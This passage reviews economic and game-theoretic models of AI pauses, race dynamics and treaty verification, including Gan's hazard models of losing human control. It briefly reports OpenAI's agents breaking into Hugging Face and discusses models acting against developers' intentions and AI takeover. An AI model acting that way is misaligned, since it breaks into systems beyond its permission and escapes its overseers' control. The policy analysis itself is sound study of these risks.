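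To see why this works, suppose the regulator sets the cap at the path it would choose with its own information. A company that always goes up to the cap follows that path exactly. If the company goes more slowly, it must have learned something that made waiting attractive even to a company that likes risk, so waiting is good for society too. The public therefore does at least as well as if the regulator had run the technology itself.

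They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only policy that has that guarantee and that the regulator would never want to abandon later. This matters because a company that expects the regulator to abandon a rule may plan for that.

The proof supports the form of the rule but does not establish a particular speed. If the regulator's evidence suggested that AI was safe, the best cap could be too high to slow anyone down. A regulator would also need to measure how far a company had scaled up, and training compute has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause was premature in hindsight, because later models had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them.

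### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that an economics journal published the following year, asks when to stop AI altogether. Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that advanced AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but that each year of using it carries a fixed risk of human extinction. The decision-maker chooses how many years to run it. People who survive keep the higher income. Another year is worth the risk as long as

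v < g / δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, so v is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

At a yearly risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, so the decision-maker should run the AI until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on risk aversion, a measure of how quickly the benefit of extra money declines.

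| Risk aversion | Yearly risk | Best time to run AI | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40 years | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 years | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 years | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | None | None |

With risk aversion of 1, the decision-maker accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to make the survivors 55 times richer. With risk aversion of 2, the decision-maker stops once incomes have risen by 57%. Running AI is worthwhile at a yearly risk of 1% but not at 2%, because the break-even risk at 10% growth is about 1.7%. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the table shows how much the results depend on them but does not establish how long anyone should run AI.

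By this standard, the AI Futures Project's example cap of 1% a month, or about 11% a year, would be far too loose. But the project expects the danger to be concentrated in a short transition, whereas the AI in Jones's simple model stays equally dangerous for as long as it runs. The model also leaves out any chance to make AI safer by waiting. Houlden (2024), in an essay also called *The AI Dilemma*, extended the model to cover pauses, and correcting the code in 2025 revealed cases in which some pause is best.

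Jones finds one important exception to the caution in the table. If AI cures diseases and extends lives, a much larger risk can be worth taking, because the value of additional years of life diminishes more slowly than the value of additional income.

### Danger per month and danger per step

The most detailed model of slowing down is in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the risk of permanently losing human control over AI below a ceiling and to limit how long AI's benefits are delayed. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Getting from the first point to the second takes 18 months at full speed.

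At full speed, a laboratory puts 45% of its compute into serving customers, 50% into capability research (making models stronger) and 5% into safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous.

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time to a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

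A powerful model is dangerous while it is in use, because each month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Each move to a stronger model adds further danger, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. If a model in use adds a hazard of 0.01 a month and moving to a much stronger one adds 0.06, a laboratory that takes six months over the move adds 0.12 in total, and one that takes a year adds 0.18. Slowing down by itself adds months of exposure without making the move any safer, so it protects people only if the laboratory or someone else uses the extra time to reduce the danger.

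The model has three main equations:

capability gained per month = φ × √(x × K)

safety knowledge gained per month = a × σ × y

hazard per month = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

In the equation for capability, K is the laboratory's total compute and x is the share used for capability research. Because of the square root, quadrupling the compute doubles the speed. The term φ measures how much AI helps research, and it rises tenfold over the period.

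In the equation for safety knowledge, σ is the knowledge that a month of research produces when safety gets its usual 5% share of compute, and y rises with that share. Returns diminish, so a laboratory that moved all its compute to safety would multiply the share by 20 but learn only 2.74 times as fast. The productivity of safety research, a, is unknown. Gan sets it to 1 for a central case, in which a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

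In the hazard equation, h is the danger per month, k is the danger per step, and S is the safety knowledge so far. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

### Why a late starter can repeat the same path

Gan assumes that a laboratory's compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratory does. Suppose it has 100 units today and would normally use 50 for capability research. If it spends a year on safety first, it will have 400 units when it resumes, and 50 will be only an eighth of them. The compute it needs for capability research also doubles every six months, so that share stays the same. The laboratory can therefore follow its original path one year late with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or customers.

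Gan calls this policy learn-then-replay. In its strictest version, the laboratory devotes all its compute to safety for a year, then gives development what it needs and safety the rest, so customers get nothing for 30 months.

This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that compute keeps doubling, because a laboratory with no customers could hardly buy four times as many chips every year unless investors or a government paid for them. Gan acknowledges that the model takes the growth of compute as given.

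### Seventeen months of safety work in a 30-month limit

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 2.82 per month, so a catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. Gan sets the ceiling on the hazard at 0.0492 per month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The hazard without safety knowledge is about 57 times that ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling.

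With all compute on safety and productivity at its central value, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months. The limit is 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and Gan allows 12 months of delay, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. That leaves about 13 months to spare, but the true productivity of safety research is unknown. If it were half the central value, the work would take about 34 months, and no policy could both complete it and stay within the limit. The work fits within 30 months only if productivity is at least 17.2/30, or about 0.57, of the central value.

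Even that is optimistic, because the calculation allocates no compute to building the stronger models and ignores the danger per step. Including that danger doubles the final hazard, which requires one more halving. Learn-then-replay satisfies both promises as long as productivity is at least 0.69 of the central value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not settle whether some other policy would work.

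### What the delay buys and what customers lose

At full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. The strictest learn-then-replay policy reduces it to 8% if safety productivity is 0.69 times its central value, and to 2% at the central value. Most of this reduction comes from keeping the monthly hazard far below its ceiling of 0.0492 for most of the time, because a hazard just under the ceiling for all 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe.

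Customers lose all the value of the services they would have received in the first two years, and 13% of the value over five years. The five-year loss is small because Gan assumes that AI services grow enormously, so most of their value comes in the later years. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, the five-year loss would be 43%.

If the regulator knew that the productivity of safety research was at least at the central value, the laboratory could study safety for 7.5 months and keep serving some customers during development. The five-year loss would then be 4.1%, with an 8% chance of catastrophe. Measuring that productivity could therefore spare customers much of the loss.

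Some protection is possible without slowing development. In a companion paper, Gan models a policy that keeps capability research at full speed and diverts compute from customer services to safety. If customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. The risk is still very high, but the policy gives rivals no extra time to catch up.

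### When to pause, and when slowing down backfires

In Gan's central case, a 12-month pause works best at the very start of development. The first model is not yet very dangerous, so waiting adds little risk, and the knowledge gained makes every later model safer. At full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. By then the current model is dangerous and little development remains to benefit from new knowledge, so a pause can do more harm than good.

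In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom often reaches a different conclusion, that developers should reach advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. His case for a later pause is stronger if researchers learn more from powerful models than from weak ones. Gan tests this by assuming that safety research triples in productivity as models improve and that half of what researchers learn early stops being useful. The best time to start the pause then moves to just after month nine, but waiting helps only slightly, with the pause cutting the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45.

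Slowing down can also make people less safe. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting the share of compute for capability research raises the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, because it lengthens exposure to dangerous models. Making researchers use older models raises it by 17. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the central case, a monthly ceiling raises the probability by 20 points and delays development by more than four years, because a lower monthly risk can add up to a higher total over many more months. An early pause helps a little even if safety research achieves nothing, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory later moves through the most dangerous stages more quickly.

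### Judgments, not measurements

Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and describes such numbers as judgments rather than estimates. Others put the risk much lower. One group of forecasters gave a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5–10%.

Gan reran the model with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, lowering the ceiling each time in line with the risk. The minimum productivity for keeping both promises did not change, but the lower ceilings make this result less reassuring. People who think AI is less dangerous may see no reason for such a strict ceiling, or for a year's delay.

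The central estimate of safety research's productivity, 8.3% a month, has even weaker support. The AI Futures Project judged that a system of strict risk limits would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve the same improvement. The estimate therefore depends on a guess about a policy that no country has tried, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

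Gan also assumes that safety knowledge keeps its full value for stronger models. If half of it were lost, the strictest learn-then-replay policy would fail even at the central productivity. But safety research may work better than Gan assumes. In the main model, the speed of learning depends on the share of a laboratory's compute spent on safety, so eight times as many chips at the same share would not speed it up. If the amount of compute also mattered, slowing down would achieve more.

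### The cost of delay

These economists measure the harm from delay mainly as lost production, income or services. Gan reports both the lost services and the risk but does not convert one into the other. Gan also does not reduce the lost services for the chance that a catastrophe would have ended them anyway, so customers' expected loss is smaller than 13% if the danger is as great as Gan assumes.

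Gan's measure leaves out people who die while waiting for treatments that AI might have discovered. Bostrom focuses on these deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would let people live for 1,400 years on average, by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. On that assumption, people alive today would live longer on average if superintelligence were built at once than if it were never built, even with a 97% chance that it killed everyone.

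Bostrom next considers waiting, which that comparison leaves out. When waiting makes AI safer, he finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, and zero when the initial risk is low and safety improves at an ordinary pace. His calculation counts only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations has more reason to wait, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

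Even if advanced AI would have prevented all 62 million deaths in a year, a year's delay would save lives on balance as long as it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Gan's policies cut the chance of catastrophe by far more than that. But if the danger is only a fraction of 1%, the deaths during the delay would outnumber the lives it could save.

Gan's calculations also leave out the difficulty of restarting after a long pause. They assume that the laboratory obeys the rule and that assessors can measure the hazard. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

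### Whether the models include public deliberation

None of these models includes citizens or legislators weighing reasons. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns by observing whether a disaster happens, and everyone holds the same opinion about the danger. In Gan's model, a delay helps by producing safety research. A citizens' assembly could also reduce the danger, for example by deciding when officials should block an AI model, but it would need time and members rather than chips.

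Koh and Sanguanmoo come closest to modeling public deliberation. In an extension of their model, a dangerous technology can become safe over time because researchers find remedies or governments build institutions and write laws. But they assume the rate at which this happens, so it would be the same whether a parliament used the time to hold hearings or did nothing.

The models also depend on answers to questions that deliberation is meant to settle, such as how strict Gan's ceiling should be and whether future generations count. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth than rich people and may accept more risk for it. A model with a single decision-maker and one attitude to risk does not capture that disagreement. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic deliberation to decide how high the speed limit should be and who should set it.

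Deliberation need not add to the delay, since an assembly could meet while researchers worked on safety. A permanent assembly could finish well within Gan's 12 months. The year would be worth more than Gan calculates if the assembly's advice led to better rules, but someone with authority would have to act on that advice before development resumed.

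## Models of rivalry: why developers may not slow down alone

Unlike a single decision-maker who controls the pace of AI, laboratories and governments have to worry about competitors. Economists study their situation with game theory, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do.

### Two laboratories and four outcomes

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the game to two rival countries, and the same payoffs can describe two laboratories. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

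| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A races | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If developer B slows down, developer A gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by slowing down. A therefore races either way, and so does B. Each gets 1.0, but each would have got 2.5 if both had slowed down.

These numbers are based on a 10% chance of catastrophe if neither laboratory races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. If one racing laboratory is instead as dangerous as two, so that the risk is 40% whenever either races, Gan's formulas give a different game.

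| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| A races | 2.2, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Racing alone now has a lower payoff than slowing down together, so A prefers to slow down if B does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Both laboratories may still race, because neither wants to slow down alone. With these payoffs, A should slow down only if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. In the original game, trust would not help, but a fine of more than 0.7 for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the other laboratory did.

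Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find a similar threshold. A company keeps going whatever its rival does when the danger is low compared with the profit from a better model, but if the danger is high enough, it wants to stop if its rival stops too. Hassabis's and Amodei's statements that they would support a slowdown if others joined are consistent with either table, since slowing down together is better than racing together in both. The games differ in whether a laboratory would keep its promise once its rivals had stopped. Amodei, whom Fudenberg and Koh quote, said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

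### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models a race in which teams can gain speed by giving up safety. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

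Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of the n teams chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Doubling the number of teams can therefore halve the level of safety. The table applies the model's formulas to μ = 2, which means that differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

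| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous in this model because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Adding more teams usually increases the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal to who wins. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

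Frontier laboratories publish test scores and release their AI models, so they are closest to the last column. But each team in this model chooses only once and cannot respond to the others, whereas real laboratories can slow down or speed up when they see a rival do so.

### The pull of a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much rivalry could matter. In its model, three laboratories race through the same stretch of development as in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Each chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value, and a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.

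A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. The minimum reduction in total hazard is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, the minimum is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule that bound all three laboratories, it would be only r, or 0.25%. Nobody could then gain on a rival by hurrying, and the laboratories would count all the danger they created instead of a third of it.

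In the model, the racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for them, they finish in 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If only one laboratory slows to that pace, its rivals cut the share of their compute that goes to research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This drop is about 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves.

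In the model, the risk of catastrophe also rises with the number of competitors, from 53% with two racing laboratories to 81% with four. Audits alone help less than one might expect. If all three laboratories had to raise their safety share from 5% to 25% of compute but could still choose their speed, they would race harder and the risk would be 54%. The White House accord also sets no limit on speed.

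Gan's value for κ, which represents how strongly a head start affects who wins, comes from assuming that laboratories race at the speed in the AI Futures Project's example, not from measurement. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but not whether it is that strong. A 69-month slowdown would also be hard to sustain if another country kept going. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule still leaves a 47% risk.

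### Companies that can respond to each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful that companies can show restraint without government intervention. In their setup, two companies can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, a fraction of the companies' top speed, and a disaster becomes possible when the better AI model gets ahead of safety research. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

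The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous racing is. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain a safe pace. If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing regardless of the rival is no longer worthwhile, but keeping pace with safety research can be. Between the two values, the companies can sustain either pattern. If α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both cut-offs, which makes restraint easier.

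In the middle range, companies can deter each other from racing by threatening to race in response. This works less well if they can hide new models, because one company could build a lead before its rival notices. Anthropic had models in internal use for months before the public saw them, so giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models could make restraint easier to sustain. Information helps here, unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because companies can use it to respond to a rival's behaviour.

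Whether companies stop racing also depends on trust. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that each suspect the other might never stop. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can backfire, because each company may prefer to wait for that proof before stopping itself.

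### What an agreement would have to verify

Laboratories in one country can rely on its courts to enforce a common rule, but rival countries have to check each other's compliance. Gan describes a plan by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China make an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Training could take place only in audited facilities, and research would be open to scrutiny.

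Inspectors would also have to look for chips that neither government had declared. The AI Futures Project calls these "dark compute" and wants countries to limit them before any agreement starts. It also wants better hardware for checking how declared chips are used, such as devices that monitor a data centre's network traffic.

Chatham House doubts that either country would accept such terms now. China cannot agree to outsiders inspecting confidential model weights and training, and the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. Chatham House thinks lasting cooperation may come only after a crisis. But rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. Training runs are harder to count than missiles,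 because the same chips can train a model or serve customers.

### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

Inspectors have to detect cheating early enough for the other country to respond. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. During the pause, both countries keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months. A follower that started cheating after one year would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that started after two years would need only 5.7. The gap between the countries' models would look the same throughout.

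Cheating has a payoff of 3.2 if it succeeds, as in the first table, but only 1.0 if the other country finds out in time and resumes the race. A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to make honesty equally attractive. As the time to respond shrinks, however, keeping that chance at 32% takes more monitoring. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, and in Gan's example the cost passes that limit after 18.9 months.

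The agreement could last through month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but it could never start if monitoring cost twice as much. A commitment to equal safety research, checked by the same inspectors, would extend the original date to month 25.5. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and an agreement at the original monitoring cost would fail from the start.

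Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs, so the dates are only illustrations. The shrinking response time has a firmer basis, because a country with more chips can catch up faster. Response time would shrink more slowly under an agreement that also limited new chips. The example also assumes that even a temporary lead is valuable. A follower that cheated from the start could overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to build AI that outperforms top experts.

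Extreme danger can also weaken an agreement. If a renewed race carried the 80% risk in Gan's larger simulation, the leader would at first rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing. Its threat to resume racing would become believable only after about six months of safety research.

### How much time the American lead provides

The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up. Gan calculates how much of China's progress would have to come from copying for both estimates to be right. In a simplified version of the calculation, the share is about 80% if the lead is six months, 94% if it is four and 58% if it is eight. If China relied entirely on its own research, it would need about six months to close a six-month lead.

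Gan's work uses the AI Futures Project's figures for both the lead and the catch-up time, so it does not independently confirm the one-year estimate. It does show why security matters, since halving the rate at which China learns from American work would extend the year by about three months.

How the United States slows down also matters. In Gan's simulation, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if the United States and China race. A 12-month American pause for safety research cuts it to 29%, but a monthly risk ceiling raises it to 97%, and making researchers use older models raises it to 87%. Both rules slow American development late, when models are most dangerous, and give China's equally dangerous models time to catch up. These results are a serious problem for two of the AI Futures Project's own proposals if China does not slow down.

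These results assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the risk is 94% even after the American pause, compared with 99% if both countries race.

### Laboratories that waited anyway

According to Axios, employees who signed the Pacing the Frontier letter said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some training in 2026 without waiting for the other to agree.

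The models are consistent with these delays. If three laboratories are level in Gan's contest, a six-week delay lowers a laboratory's chance of winning from 33% to about 31%. A laboratory may accept that loss to repair its own security or avoid a scandal, benefits that the simple payoff tables leave out. The delays therefore disprove the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. They provide little evidence about whether a laboratory would pause for a year, which would lower its chance of winning to about 17%.

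### Whether talk of a race helps cause one

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the contest to build human-level AI need not be a prisoner's dilemma. It also argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If the contest is closer to an assurance game, in which each side prefers to slow down as long as the others do, a laboratory that keeps hearing that its rivals will never stop may race even though it would have joined a slowdown.

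Talk of a race can also increase enmity. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk of disaster rises from 23% to 42% if two well-informed teams are persuaded that a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, instead of half as bad. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Axios, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The United States started that project partly because it feared a German atomic bomb, and continued it after Germany surrendered.

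*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which coming second is so bad that rivals race however large the shared catastrophe would be. Calmer language would achieve little under those conditions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, enough danger makes restraint possible. Outsiders cannot easily tell which model fits, because a laboratory that races out of fear behaves much like one that races for profit.

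### A step one laboratory can take alone

Rosenbacke and colleagues look for a measure that an AI company could adopt without losing ground to its rivals. They propose that the company publish who inside it can stop a model's training or use, who outside it checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. Each answer would include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and evidence that someone has used or tested the power to stop. If nobody has, the company would say so.

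The company would also publish how long it takes to build a system and how long to check one. Later, a contract could give an outsider the power to stop it, and a law could make the arrangement permanent. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined 50 older safeguards, including referees in sport and the cord that lets any Toyota worker halt the production line. They found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. But their list consists of safeguards that people still remember, so it may leave out many that rivals ignored and companies later dropped.

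Publishing these answers would not require a laboratory to slow down or reveal how capable its models are, so it avoids most of the disadvantage of acting alone. For the same reason, it would not remove the incentive to race, and the person with the power to stop would still have to decide whether to let a rival get ahead. But publication could make an agreement easier, because rivals would know whose decision they were relying on and whether that person had ever stopped anything.
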